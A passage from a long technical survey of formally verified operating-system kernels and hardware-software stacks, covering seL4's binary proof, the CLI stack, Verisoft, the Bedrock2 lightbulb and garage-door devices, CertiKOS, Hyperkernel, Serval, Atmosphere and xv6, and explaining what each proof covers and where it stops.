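Decompiling the binary took another six to eight hours. seL4 has 540 C functions, but there are far fewer pairs because gcc copies many small functions into the functions that call them.

At -O1 the tool proved every function that the 2009 proof had covered. Of the 26 functions it did not attempt, 21 control the hardware directly, and the 2009 proof had left those out too. Three were kernel start-up functions with nested loops, which the tool could not handle. The other two were part of the optional fast path and had hardware operations copied into them. At -O2 gcc copied such operations into 47 functions, and most of the 18 failures came from loops gcc had rearranged. Using -O1 to get the proof made system calls 15–20% slower.

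Sewell's 2017 version nearly closed that gap. At -O2 it checked 258 pairs with three failures, two of which he knew how to fix, and skipped 16 pairs that had no C code to compare. The run took over four days on a 16-core machine, including almost 19 hours on a single function. He also had to adjust the source in places, mostly by telling gcc not to copy certain functions into others. He had no satisfactory solution for the setting that makes the binary as small as possible.

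The 2013 experiment found no bugs in gcc. However, the seL4 team had already rearranged code or switched off options to avoid compiler bugs it had run into before, which weakens the result as evidence that gcc is correct. The experiment did find places where gcc relied on a rule of C that the 2009 proof had not established.

The most time-consuming of these concerned arrays. When a program reads `p[42]`, the compiler may assume that a single array stretches from `p[0]` to `p[42]`. gcc used this rule to infer that two of seL4's message buffers could not overlap, which allowed it to reorder reads and writes to them. Sewell added the rule to what had to be proved about the C code and found that it was false as first stated. The proof records the type of data in each part of memory, but when the kernel created a table of capabilities, the record listed each slot and not the array that the slots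 formed. Correcting this and repairing the proofs took seven weeks. The team would have had to do this work even with a verified compiler, because such a compiler's theorem also holds only for programs that follow the compiler's rules.

### What the binary proof leaves out

The validation does not cover seL4's roughly 600 lines of assembly code. It also leaves out volatile accesses, which are reads and writes that C code uses to control hardware and that may have effects beyond changing memory. It covers the binary only as a file, so the team had to assume that the machine loads the file into memory correctly and that the kernel's code, fixed data and stack start out in memory that nothing else uses.

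The argument is also split across several tools, none of which contains a theorem linking the specification to the binary. Isabelle/HOL checks the steps from the specification to the C graph, and HOL4 checks the decompilation. A standalone program written by Sewell compares the two graphs using SMT solvers. In 2013 it tried Z3 on each problem for two seconds, then SONOLAR if Z3 failed. The step from the decompiler's output to a graph had no proof at first, but the later decompiler produces graphs directly and proves them correct in HOL4.

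That leaves Sewell's program and the solvers to trust. He began moving the comparison into Isabelle/HOL in *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised C* (2014). By 2017 he had proved the program's main rules there, but could not yet replay whole proofs. He also found that the program did not check a condition on one of its rules, so it could in principle have accepted an invalid proof, although the proofs it generates itself always meet the condition. This link is therefore weaker than those Isabelle checks, but it is still far better than trusting gcc, because a wrong binary would get through only if gcc made a mistake and the checking tools made another that happened to hide it.

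### Which platforms have a binary proof

The tools must be run on each binary separately. If a manufacturer changes the compiler version or an option, the old result does not apply to the new binary. The new run may also require manual work. Sewell and colleagues changed gcc versions a few times during the project and had to adjust their treatment of the stack each time.

Moving to another processor requires a model of the new instruction set and a decompiler for it. Matthew Brecknell, Zoltan Kocsis and others built such a toolchain for 64-bit RISC-V, using a formal model of the instruction set from the research institute SRI, according to *Proving compilation correctness*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Heiser (2021) announced the result that May in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*. It was the first binary proof of seL4 for any 64-bit processor.

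The seL4 Foundation lists binary proofs for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, but not for 64-bit Arm. On the two listed architectures, the integrity and confidentiality results also extend to the binary. In 2022 Proofcraft was still seeking money to port the binary proof to 64-bit Arm, according to its *seL4 verification roadmap*, and Gernot Heiser estimated the remaining work at a few person-years of highly specialised labour. Proofcraft completed a confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in August 2026, but it applies to the C code, so anyone who relies on it must still trust the compiler.

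Buyers could easily miss this distinction. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* calls a board "Verified" when it has proofs of functional correctness, integrity and information flow, and the definition does not mention the binary.

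## Small systems proved down to the processor's circuits

The binary proofs of seL4 and xv6 use formal definitions of an instruction set, so relying on them means trusting that the chip follows the definition. A processor's designers can also prove that a description of its circuits refines the instruction set. Since the 1980s a few teams have tried to join such a proof to proofs about software. All of them used much simpler processors than the ones people buy, and ran much simpler software on them.

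### The CLI stack

Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI), of Austin, Texas, built the first such system. *An approach to systems verification* (Bevier, Hunt and colleagues, 1989) summarises its four parts. Warren Hunt designed a microprocessor, the FM8502, as a network of logic gates and proved that the gates implement its instruction set. J Moore wrote an assembler and linker for a language called Piton and proved that the resulting machine code behaves as Piton's definition requires. William Young did the same for a compiler from a small Pascal-like language to Piton. The fourth part was William Bevier's kernel, Kit. All four used the Boyer-Moore theorem prover. Together, the first three theorems imply that a program in Young's language, once compiled, assembled and loaded, runs on the gates as the language's definition requires.

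Nobody could manufacture the FM8502, because its design ignored physical limits such as how many other gates one gate can drive. In 1991 Hunt and Bishop Brock designed a manufacturable successor, the FM9001, and Moore adapted his assembler and its proof to the new chip. Matt Wilding then wrote a program for the FM9001 that plays Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles. Nobody had tested the chip, the Piton tools or the program in the usual way, and each worked the first time.

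Bevier (1988) verified the Kit kernel for an invented machine called TM ("target machine") rather than for either processor, and assumed that engineers could build TM. The company therefore had application programs proved down to the gates, but a kernel proved only down to an instruction set.

### What Kit's theorem guarantees

Kit, short for "kernel for isolated tasks", runs a fixed number of programs, called tasks. It gives each task a turn on the processor, passes one-word messages between tasks and exchanges characters with devices. Kit is about 300 instructions long. It cannot create new tasks, and it has no file system or shared memory.

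Its main theorem compares the shared machine with an imaginary arrangement in which each task has a computer to itself. Let *s* be a state of TM with Kit in memory. Let view_i(*s*) be the part of that state that task *i* can access, namely its registers, its memory and the message buffers. Slightly simplified, the theorem is:

```
view_i( TM(s, e') )  =  Task( view_i(s), e_i )
```

The left side runs the whole machine through a sequence of device events, e', and then picks out task *i*. The right side runs task *i* alone. The list e_i records when the task gets to run and how the buffers change while it waits. The definition of Task allows nothing else about a waiting task to change. Since the two sides are equal, other tasks cannot alter task *i*'s registers or memory. They can affect it only through messages and by taking turns on the processor.

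Suppose task 1 has a running total in register 2 when the clock interrupts it. Kit must save the total, let task 2 use the register, and put the total back before task 1 continues. If Kit did not put it back, the left side would contain task 2's number and the right side task 1's total, and the proof would fail. The proof exposed a subtler bug of this kind in Kit. If a task asked for a kernel service and a device interrupted before Kit had handled the request, Kit restored the task's state incorrectly and the request was lost. Testing would probably have missed this bug because it appears only when an interrupt arrives in that interval.

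Bevier's theorem has a weakness that the seL4 proof does not. His proof starts from a run of the specification and finds a matching run of the machine, whereas the seL4 proof starts from any run of the code and finds a matching run of the specification. Bevier's specification handles an interrupt in one step, but Kit needs many, so the proof chooses a sequence e' that leaves Kit enough time. Bevier's informal reading is that Kit follows its specification "when I/O interrupts don't arrive too quickly". A gap between interrupts as long as Kit's slowest service is enough, but someone would have to check that the real devices leave such gaps.

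TM is a 16-bit machine with one processor, 65,536 words of memory and only the instructions that Kit needs. Two special registers mark the limits of the running task's memory. It has no page tables, which would let a kernel assemble a program's memory from scattered pages, and no disk that runs at the same time as the processor. Bevier did not model an existing processor because he thought formalising one after the fact tended to be "difficult, if not impossible". The Arm model behind seL4's binary proof shows he was too pessimistic, although it took many years of work.

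### Verisoft: a kernel above verified gates

The German project Verisoft, which began in 2003, set out to verify a single stack that included both the kernel and the processor's circuits. It aimed to prove that a compiled email client works correctly when running on the project's operating system and the gates of its processor.

The processor, VAMP, is a variant of DLX, an instruction set from a computer architecture textbook. It works on several instructions at once, handles interrupts and has a simple form of page table. Researchers built it, and hardly anyone has used it outside their project.

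The kernel has two layers. The lower one, CVM, contains the assembly code and makes each program appear to have its own machine. It also moves pages between memory and disk, so it includes a disk driver, which a strict microkernel would leave to an ordinary program. The upper layer, VAMOS, provides the system calls. Above the kernel, a program with extra rights provides files and network connections to applications such as the email client.

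The team wrote most of this software in C0, a C-like language as strict as Pascal. C0 does not allow pointer arithmetic or unsafe type conversions, which rules out the page-table expression that prevented the seL4 team from joining its proof to CompCert's. Where the kernel had to control the hardware, the programmers inserted assembly code, and the compiler's proof covers both languages together. The compiler does not optimise, and the part that reads the program text is unverified. Wolfgang Paul, Verisoft's scientific director, considered a hundredfold slowdown acceptable if it made verification easier.

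The compiler was written in C0, the language it compiled, so the team needed another way to produce its first binary. They generated an executable version from the compiler's specification in the proof assistant and, as a second check, applied translation validation to the first compilation.

By about 2008 the team had used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check roughly three quarters of the proofs, and the rest existed on paper. The gate-level proof was in another proof assistant, PVS, so the team had to copy the definition of the instruction set from one to the other. In 2010 they combined their results on the microkernel into a single theorem, which covers its assembly code and devices running alongside the processor. They do not seem to have gone on to prove the theorem they had planned about the email client.

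A successor project, Verisoft XT, started in 2007 and tried to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's commercial hypervisor. A hypervisor is a kernel that runs whole operating systems as its user programs. Hyper-V runs on x86 processors with several cores, and its programmers had not written it to be verified. The researchers used VCC, a tool that translates C code annotated with invariants into formulas for an SMT solver to check. When the project ended in 2010, they had verified some of the most difficult code but not the whole hypervisor.

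They also lacked an argument connecting results about C functions to the running machine. For example, VCC assumes that C code has a stack and that its memory keeps its contents. A hypervisor must provide both itself by setting up page tables, so a complete proof must show that it sets them up correctly. Even with that argument, the proof would have stopped at a model of x86, because the manufacturers do not publish their circuits.

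### Doing without a kernel

Later teams extended their proofs down to the processor's circuits by leaving out the kernel. If one program has the whole processor to itself, they don't have to verify memory protection or task switching.

CakeML is a functional programming language with a compiler verified in the proof assistant HOL4. The compiler already produced code for x86 and Arm, but no verified circuits existed for those instruction sets, so in 2019 researchers from the project introduced Silver, a small processor with its own instruction set. They proved it correct down to Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and ran it on an FPGA, a chip with user-configurable logic. Unverified tools translate the Verilog into the chip's configuration.

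The programs on Silver include the CakeML compiler and a proof checker, both far more complicated than Kit. But they interact with the outside world much less than a kernel does. Their input is already in memory when they start, and they process it and write out a result.

In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues criticise earlier work for limiting interaction in this way and for inventing simplified instruction sets and unrealistic forms of input and output. Their own device switches a lightbulb on and off in response to network packets, and its processor implements RISC-V, an instruction set in commercial use. They described the processor in Kami, a hardware language embedded in Rocq.

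The software is written in Bedrock2, which resembles early C except that every variable is a machine word. Its compiler translates a program in several phases, which include breaking up long expressions, assigning variables to registers and storing on the stack any variables that do not fit in registers. The researchers proved in Rocq that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. Since the application, drivers, compiler and processor are all formalised in Rocq, a single theorem covers them, whereas seL4's binary proof has no such theorem.

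### The lightbulb theorem and the layers that drop out

The theorem concerns the sequence of reads and writes by which the processor communicates with the network controller and the lamp. It first defines which sequences are acceptable. An acceptable sequence begins with the steps that start the network controller. After that come any number of rounds, and in each round one of three things happens:

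- The processor asks for a packet and there is none.
- It receives an invalid packet and leaves the lamp alone.
- It receives a valid packet containing an on or off command and sets the lamp accordingly.

If the processor starts with the program's bytes in memory, then at every moment the reads and writes so far form the beginning of an acceptable sequence, whatever packets an attacker sends. For example, the theorem rules out any run in which a packet too long for the driver's buffer overwrites part of the program and lets the attacker switch on the lamp without a valid command, because that run would contain an unacceptable write. Like the xv6 theorem, this one is purely a safety property.

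The proof goes through several intermediate descriptions. Writing "⊆" for "is included in", its outline is:

```
sequences the circuits can produce  ⊆  sequences RISC-V allows for these bytes
sequences RISC-V allows             ⊆  sequences the Bedrock2 program allows
sequences the program allows        ⊆  acceptable sequences
```

Together, the three lines show that the circuits can produce only acceptable sequences. RISC-V and Bedrock2 are used in the intermediate steps but do not appear in the conclusion, so readers can understand what the theorem guarantees without reading their definitions.

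Suppose the formal definition of RISC-V wrongly treats −1 as a large positive number in the instruction that checks whether one number is less than another. If the processor's designers built the instruction correctly, the circuits would not match the definition and the first line could not be proved. If they made the same mistake in the circuits, the second line would still require the compiler to produce code that works on the faulty processor. The lightbulb would behave correctly, but other people's RISC-V programs might not run properly on it.

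Users must still trust the definition of acceptable sequences, the formal meaning of Kami, the Rocq checker and everything below the Kami description. Unverified tools turn that description into a configuration for an FPGA. The network controller is a separate chip, and nobody has verified that it correctly passes on what arrives on the cable.

### A larger program, without the circuits

The next device from this line of work has more ambitious software, but its proof covers fewer layers of the stack. In *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) verified a garage-door opener that acts only on authenticated network messages. It sends packets as well as receiving them, and it uses elliptic-curve cryptography to identify the sender.

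The researchers verified some of the garage-door system's libraries as functional programs, others as C-like code and others directly as machine code, and combined the results into one theorem in Rocq. This theorem, presented in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, relates machine code to network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves. Its statement doesn't refer to any programming language above machine code, but it does include the definition of RISC-V. A mistake in that definition could therefore make the theorem misleading, whereas the lightbulb's theorem doesn't have this problem. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) accordingly describes the lightbulb as a complete software-hardware device, and the garage-door system as a server running on a microcontroller.

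Like seL4's confidentiality theorem, the garage-door theorem does not rule out timing leaks, which might reveal the opener's secret key. The 2025 work extends the Bedrock2 compiler's proof to cover such leaks, but the extended proof stops at machine code. Knox, a framework for small security devices, reaches the circuits. It compares a circuit and its software with a specification of the device, and rules out timing leaks as well as ordinary bugs. Because it makes this comparison without intermediate layers, it cannot handle public-key cryptography, which the garage-door opener uses.

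### What the processors lacked

| System | Lowest level in the proof | Several cores | Interrupts | Page tables | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLI programs on the FM9001 | Gates | No | No | No | No |
| Kit on TM | Invented instruction set | No | Yes | No | No |
| Verisoft on VAMP | Gates | No | Yes | Yes, simple | No |
| CakeML on Silver | Verilog | No | No | No | No |
| Lightbulb | Kami circuits | No | No | No | No |
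| Garage-door opener | RISC-V machine code | No | No | No | No |

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write memory without going through the processor core. Kaashoek and Zeldovich cover all four features in the xv6 proof, but they assume that their model of the machine is correct.

The lightbulb's processor has no interrupts, so it must repeatedly check whether a packet has arrived. Polling is adequate for a lamp, but a kernel that shares a processor among untrusted programs needs interrupts to regain control from a program that never yields. It also needs page tables, or something like TM's two registers, to protect its own memory. Of the systems in the table, only Verisoft tried to prove a kernel with these features on top of verified gates.

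Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala have since added a verified trap handler, a small piece of what a kernel would need, to the Bedrock2 tools. A trap handler is code that the processor jumps to when it cannot execute an instruction. If a program tries to multiply on a processor without a multiplier, this handler computes the product in software and returns to the program. They wrote it partly in a C-like language and partly in assembly, and their proof reaches the handler's binary. The Bedrock2 compiler's proof assumes a machine without the control registers that traps use, so they had to prove that compiled code still behaves correctly on a machine that has them.

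## Other verified kernels and where their proofs stop

Few teams have tried to extend their proofs to the processor's circuits. Most kernels verified since seL4 run on processors already in use, and their builders worked on two other limits of the seL4 proof, which covers a single core and took years to write by hand. CertiKOS handles several cores by dividing the kernel into thin layers, and its proof ends at assembly code. Hyperkernel uses an SMT solver for most of the proving, and its proof ends at a compiler's intermediate code. Atmosphere is written in Rust, whose rules reduce the amount that must be proved, and its proof ends at the source code.

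### CertiKOS: many layers and several cores

On a machine with two cores, one core can act between any two instructions of the other. If each runs 20 instructions, there are more than 100 billion possible orders, too many to check one by one. seL4's unverified multicore version mostly avoids this problem with a single lock. Linux instead uses fine-grained locks, each protecting one data structure, so two cores can work in different parts of the kernel at once.

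In 2016 a group at Yale published the first functional correctness proof of a general-purpose kernel with such locks. The kernel, mC2, has 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly and can host Linux in virtual machines (Gu, Shao and colleagues, *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, 2019). The group built it with CertiKOS, a framework for proofs in Rocq.

Each layer of the kernel offers operations to the layers above it, and its code uses only operations from the layers below. Locks use the processor's special instructions, shared queues use locks, and the scheduler uses queues. Once the team has proved a layer correct, proofs about the layers above use only its specification.

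This works only if the specification describes everything that the code above could notice. Gu and colleagues therefore prove contextual refinement for each layer:

```
for every program P that uses the specification correctly:
   what P can do with the layer's real code
       ⊆  what P can do with the layer's specification
```

P may be a user's program or the next layer of the kernel, which is why the proofs can be combined. The statement must also hold whatever the other cores do, provided they follow certain rules.

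### A lock as a layer

One of mC2's locks works like the numbered tickets at a shop counter. Simplified, the code is:

```c
void acquire(struct lock *l) {
  unsigned mine = take_ticket(&l->next);  /* read next and add 1 to it */
  while (l->serving != mine)
    ;                                     /* wait */
}

void release(struct lock *l) {
  l->serving = l->serving + 1;
}
```

`take_ticket` uses an x86 instruction that reads a number and increases it before any other core can intervene. Suppose `next` and `serving` are both 5 and two cores want the lock. The proof describes a run as a log of the actions that other cores can see, and the lock's layer replaces a long log with a short one:

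```
below the lock layer:            above it:
  core 1 takes ticket 5
  core 2 takes ticket 6
  core 2 reads serving = 5
  core 1 reads serving = 5         core 1 acquires the lock
  core 2 reads serving = 5
  core 1 sets serving to 6         core 1 releases the lock
  core 2 reads serving = 6         core 2 acquires the lock
  core 2 sets serving to 7         core 2 releases the lock
```

The team proves this one core at a time. Core 1's code is then an ordinary sequential program, except that at certain points it receives a list of what the other cores have just done. The proof must work for every list that follows certain rules, one of which is that a core holding the lock releases it within some number of steps, *m*.

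Two cores can never hold the lock at once, because no two waiting cores have the same ticket and only the core whose ticket equals `serving` can take the lock. If the hardware lets every core run at least once in every *n* steps, a waiting core gets its turn within *n* × *m* × (number of cores) iterations of the waiting loop. The team then shows that core 1 follows the rules its proof assumes the other cores follow. The same is true of every core, so the separate proofs combine into one about the whole machine.

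The proof doesn't have to account for the other cores' actions before every instruction. While core 1 holds a lock, no other core may touch the data it protects, so the proof can defer their actions until core 1 next does something visible to them. To justify this, the model gives a core its own copy of the data when it takes the lock and marks the shared copy as invalid. A program that uses an invalid copy gets stuck, so proving that the kernel never gets stuck also proves that two cores never access the same data without a lock. The copies exist only in the proof and add no overhead when the kernel runs.

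The team's first version of the loop waited while `serving < mine`. It passed all their tests, but the attempt to prove the lock correct exposed a bug. Tickets are 32-bit numbers, so ticket 0 follows ticket 4,294,967,295. Because `serving` was not less than 0, a core with ticket 0 would enter without waiting, even if another core held the lock.

The lock's specification does not mention tickets. mC2 has a second kind of lock, in which waiting cores join a linked list. The kernel can use either kind because both offer the same operations.

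### Where the CertiKOS proof ends

Gu and colleagues also prove that every system call eventually returns, a liveness property that the xv6 theorem lacks. While working on this proof, they found that a queue design in a popular operating systems textbook could leave a thread asleep forever.

The CertiKOS team wrote most of the kernel in a variant of C and compiled it with CompCertX, their extension of the verified compiler CompCert. CompCertX translates one layer at a time, and its proof guarantees that the resulting assembly code meets the layer's specification. The team can then combine this code with functions written directly in assembly. The function that switches between threads has to be written in assembly because it starts in one thread and returns in another, which breaks the rules for C functions. One proof covers both the compiled code and the handwritten assembly, unlike in seL4.

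The proof stops at assembly code, so it relies on the assembler to translate that code correctly into bytes. The boot loader, the code that first sets up the cores and devices, and some drivers are also unverified. The model also assumes that every core sees a write as soon as it happens, but a real x86 core can briefly buffer its writes before other cores see them. Gu and colleagues believe that the proof would survive a more accurate model, because locks protect all the shared data, but they have not proved it.

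### Hyperkernel: system calls without loops

CertiKOS still required tens of thousands of lines of handwritten proof. In *Hyperkernel*, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid handwritten proof. They started from xv6 and redesigned its system calls so that the SMT solver Z3 could verify them automatically. The programmer still has to write the C code, a specification in Python, the relation between the two and any invariants.

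The tool runs each system call symbolically, treating the arguments and the kernel's data as unknowns and following every branch. It then uses Z3 to search for a counterexample to refinement.

Loops are the main obstacle, because the tool must write out every iteration. The allocator with four pages would give it four copies of the loop body, but a machine with a million pages would give it a million. In Hyperkernel, the program therefore chooses the page, and the kernel only checks the choice:

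```c
int alloc(unsigned i) {
  if (i >= NPAGES || !is_free[i])
    return -1;
  is_free[i] = 0;
  return 0;
}
```

This takes the same few steps however many pages there are. When Nelson and colleagues raised the maximum number of pages a hundredfold, verification did not take noticeably longer.

Hyperkernel changes other calls in the same way. In Unix, a program refers to an open file by a small number, and the call `dup` creates a second number for the same file. Unix requires the kernel to search for the lowest unused number, but Hyperkernel makes the program pick one. Hyperkernel also replaces `fork`, which copies a whole process, with a much simpler call that creates a nearly empty process and leaves the copying to libraries outside the kernel. When a process dies, other programs reclaim its memory one page per call. The kernel counts the remaining pages and does not reuse the dead process's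 number until the count is zero.

The designers also had to keep other activity from interfering with a call. Like the verified version of seL4, Hyperkernel runs on one core with interrupts off inside the kernel, but it has no long calls that it would need to stop partway through. Devices that use DMA can write to memory at any time, so the kernel confines them to a fixed region, and the proof assumes that a read from that region could return any value.

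Z3 checks all 50 of the kernel's entry points in about 15 minutes on an eight-core machine. Once the tools were in place, one of the researchers could verify a newly written system call within an hour.

### A second specification, and an objection

These checks would miss a bug that was in both the code and the specification. So Nelson and colleagues wrote a second, more general specification, with statements such as "a file's reference count equals the number of references to it", and had Z3 check the first specification against it. This exposed a bug that the code and the first specification shared. Some system calls treated an entry in the table of open files as unused if its reference count was zero, while others checked its type, and the two did not always agree.

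The proof applies to LLVM's intermediate representation, the form into which the compiler translates C before it generates instructions for a particular processor. This form has simpler rules than C, and errors in the translation from C cannot undermine the proof. But the rest of the compiler, which produces the binary, must be trusted, as must the start-up code and the assembly code that saves and restores registers. Nelson and colleagues wrote separate checkers for some of the remaining risks, such as kernel stack overflow.

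Gernot Heiser (2018), who had reviewed the Hyperkernel paper, called the automation "an impressive achievement" but the kernel "a toy system". He argued that Hyperkernel's ban on unbounded loops would keep the method from working on real systems, including seL4. Heiser has an obvious interest in the comparison, but Nelson and colleagues agree about seL4, because when it takes back a capability it must also find every capability derived from that one, and their number has no fixed limit. Hyperkernel could still run a web server and some unmodified Linux programs. The method seems to suit systems that do little in each call, and its inventors later looked for more such systems.

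### Serval: the same idea on RISC-V binaries

They found them among security monitors, small privileged programs that do little except keep other programs apart. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval*, describe a framework that can check such monitors as binaries. To support an instruction set, a developer writes an interpreter for it, a program that carries out one instruction after another. Serval then runs the interpreter on unknown values. Take this program, which is meant to compute the absolute value of a 64-bit number:

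```
0: bgez a0, 2     ; if a0 is 0 or more, go to line 2
1: neg  a0, a0    ; otherwise replace a0 by -a0
2: ret
```

Serval starts with an unknown number X in a0. After line 0, the next line is 2 if X ≥ 0 and 1 otherwise. Serval follows these two cases separately, because with a single unknown line number it would have to consider every instruction in the program as the possible next one. It then combines the results, so a0 holds X if X ≥ 0 and −X otherwise. If the specification requires that the result is never negative, the solver finds a counterexample, −2⁶³. The largest signed 64-bit number is 2⁶³ − 1, so negating −2⁶³ overflows and gives −2⁶³ again. Splitting cases like this is one of several optimisations in Serval. Without these optimisations, none of the monitors' functional correctness proofs finished.

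Serval's RISC-V verifier reads the binary, so the proof does not depend on gcc, the assembler or the linker. A standard tool translates the bytes into instructions. Serval turns these back into bytes and checks that they match the originals, so the proof does not depend on that tool either. It still depends on Serval, the solver, the interpreter's model of RISC-V and the chip. Nelson and colleagues found two bugs in the processor they used and had to work around them.

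They moved an earlier, single-core version of CertiKOS to RISC-V and verified it in this way. That version has 32 layers but only three system calls, none of which needs an unbounded loop. The work also revealed two gaps in what the original proof guaranteed. First, the CertiKOS specification ignored the memory that the kernel used to load a new program, because the team had trusted the loading code and not verified it. Second, the security theorem did not restrict what a new process could learn from its parent, which allowed a leak. CertiKOS numbered each process's children in order, so if process 1 could have three children, they would be 4, 5 and 6, and child 5 could infer that its parent had already created another child. In the new version, the parent chooses the child's number.

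Serval has the same basic limits as Hyperkernel. It cannot handle unbounded loops or multiple cores, and it cannot express some theorems, such as the original security theorem for CertiKOS. That theorem compares runs in which other processes may take any number of steps, so Nelson and colleagues had to prove properties of single steps instead.

### Atmosphere: what Rust's rules contribute

The Hyperkernel team wrote their first version in Rust, hoping that its safety rules would simplify the proof, but abandoned the language partly because it was hard to describe in logic. *Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) later used Verus, a verifier for Rust, to prove functional correctness for a microkernel with processes, threads, message passing and virtual memory. The microkernel runs on several cores, but a single lock allows only one of them to run kernel code at a time.

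In Rust, every value has one owner. Other code can borrow the value, but while one piece of code can change it, no other code can use it. The compiler rejects programs that break this rule. Consider a function that lowers one thread's priority while it has access to another thread:

```rust
fn lower(a: &mut Thread, b: &Thread) {
    a.priority = 50;
}
```

In C, `a` and `b` could point to the same thread, so a proof that `b` keeps its priority would first have to show that they do not. In Rust, `&mut` means that `a` is the only way to reach that thread during the call, and the compiler rejects a call that passes the same thread twice. Verus can therefore leave this check out of the formulas it gives to Z3, which makes them much smaller.

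Kernels, however, use many structures that break the ownership rule, such as doubly linked lists, in which two neighbours point to each item. For these, Verus separates the pointer from the permission to use it. The pointer is a number that code can copy freely. The permission exists only in the proof, cannot be copied, and records what the pointer leads to. To read or write through the pointer, code must supply the permission, which it gives up when it frees the memory. Any code that follows an old pointer to a deleted thread will therefore fail to verify.

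In Atmosphere, Chen and colleagues keep the permissions for all objects of one kind in a single table. If each object held the permissions for the objects below it, which is the obvious design, proving a statement about a whole tree would mean working down level by level, and SMT solvers are bad at reasoning that repeats an unknown number of times.

For example, the kernel arranges groups of processes, called containers, in a tree, and the proof records each container's path from the root. Suppose container *c* has the path [root, *a*, *b*]. With the single table, one can state directly that the path of *b* is [root, *a*] and the path of *a* is [root], and likewise for containers at any depth, so the solver does not have to traverse the tree.

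To measure the benefit, Chen and colleagues compared their page-table code with similar code from NrOS, another kernel whose developers use Verus but store permissions level by level. NrOS needed 13.3 lines of proof per line of code, and Atmosphere needed 4.4. Checking the proof on one thread took 112 seconds for NrOS and 33 for Atmosphere. The comparison is reasonably fair because the two programs, though not identical, do much the same job and are verified with the same tool.

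### What Atmosphere's figures leave out

The whole microkernel has 6,048 lines of verified code and 20,098 lines of specification and proof, a ratio of 3.32 lines of specification and proof per line of code. Verus checks it in 15 seconds on a recent laptop using 32 threads, or 47 seconds using one. According to Chen and colleagues, this is less time than compiling the kernel takes, so a developer can check the proof after every small change. A message and its reply take 1,058 processor cycles, compared with 1,026 on seL4.

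The ratio counts only the verified code. Atmosphere also has about 3,000 lines of trusted Rust, which set up the processor, interrupts and devices, and 172 lines of trusted assembly. Verus could not yet handle some ways of changing data in place, so Chen and colleagues added another 300 lines of trusted functions. They also assumed some basic facts about sequences that they could have proved.

The proof stops at the Rust source, so it relies on the Rust compiler to translate the code correctly, as the proof of a C kernel relies on gcc if there is no binary proof. It also relies on the compiler to enforce the ownership rules, because Verus assumes they hold, and a compiler bug could let through code for which the proof is invalid. Verus and Z3 must also be trusted.

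Chen and colleagues also proved a security theorem for a system with two untrusted containers and a third, verified container that serves both. Neither untrusted container can affect what the other observes, whatever system calls they make. A system arranged differently would need its own version of the proof. The theorem does not cover timing, and a long system call from one container can hold the kernel's only lock and delay the other.

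### Komodo, SeKVM and VeriSMo

Three other projects verified privileged software that protects programs from the operating system or hypervisor managing them. Komodo (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, *Komodo*, 2017) runs on Arm processors and guards enclaves, which are programs whose memory the operating system cannot read. Its proof covers Arm assembly code on a single core and assumes that the assembler, linker and boot loader are correct. The Serval team later moved Komodo's early C prototype to RISC-V and verified the binary. SeKVM is a version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Its builders moved the most privileged functions into a small component and used a layered proof in Rocq to show that the rest of Linux cannot read or change a virtual machine's data. Unlike CertiKOS's proofs, theirs account for Arm's relaxed memory, in which cores may see one another's writes in different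 orders. VeriSMo protects virtual machines on AMD processors from the hypervisor that runs them. Like Atmosphere, it is written in Rust and verified with Verus, so its proof stops at the source code. Chen and colleagues report that it has only two lines of proof per line of code, which they attribute to its simpler data structures and its developers' willingness to let the solver run for longer. Checking it on one thread takes 61 minutes, compared with three and a half for Atmosphere on the same machine.

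## The xv6 proof: a small Unix verified as machine code

The xv6 proof starts from the bytes of a kernel that runs on eight cores, and it accounts for a disk that reads and writes memory on its own and for power failure at any moment. Serval can also check binaries, but only for single-core systems. The CertiKOS proof covers several cores but ends at assembly code.

xv6 dates from the summer of 2006 and moved to RISC-V in 2019, according to MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system*. Kaashoek and others modelled it on the sixth edition of Unix. They added support for several processors, which MIT says was partly to make students deal with locks and threads. xv6 runs many processes at once and can interrupt any of them, even in the middle of a system call. It has pipes, a file system that survives crashes, and a disk driver. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725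 instructions.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept xv6's design, whereas Nelson and colleagues redesigned its system calls for Hyperkernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed bugs and made a few other small changes, such as removing a debugging aid that read the process table without taking locks. Where the code was correct for an obscure reason, they based the proof on that reason.

For example, a program file specifies how much memory the program needs, and a malicious file can request an enormous amount. The kernel keeps a special page at the top of every program's address space. If it tried to place the program's memory over that page, it would panic, stopping the whole machine. xv6 has no check against this, but the kernel allocates memory from the bottom up, so it would run out of physical memory before reaching that page. The proof uses this to show by contradiction that the panic cannot happen.

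### What may appear on the console

The main theorem is about what someone sitting at the machine can observe, namely the power going on and off and the characters that pass through the console. It assumes that memory contains the bytes of the kernel binary at every start, and that the disk contains the bytes of a particular disk image at the first start. That image includes the first program, `init`, the shell, `sh`, and a few commands. A legal session might go like this:

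1. The power goes on. The console shows the message `init: starting sh` and then the shell's prompt, a dollar sign.
2. The user types `echo hello world`, and the shell answers `hello world`.
3. The user types `echo again > f`, which stores the word "again" in a file named `f` and prints nothing.
4. The power fails and returns, and the opening message and the prompt appear once more.
5. The user types `cat f | grep a`, which prints every line of the file that contains an "a". The answer is `again`.

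The theorem also permits certain errors, such as the shell printing `exec echo failed` when memory runs out. But if the user types `echo foo`, the machine can never print `bar`.

This statement rules out many bugs. If the kernel restored the wrong register after an interrupt, gave the same page of memory to two programs or lost part of a file in a power failure, some run would produce illegal output. The proof has to exclude all such runs, including those in which the eight cores interfere with one another in unlikely ways.

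The user can also type commands that end the promise about the console:

| The user types | Legal output afterwards | Legal output after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| `echo foo` | `foo` or a listed error | As specified |
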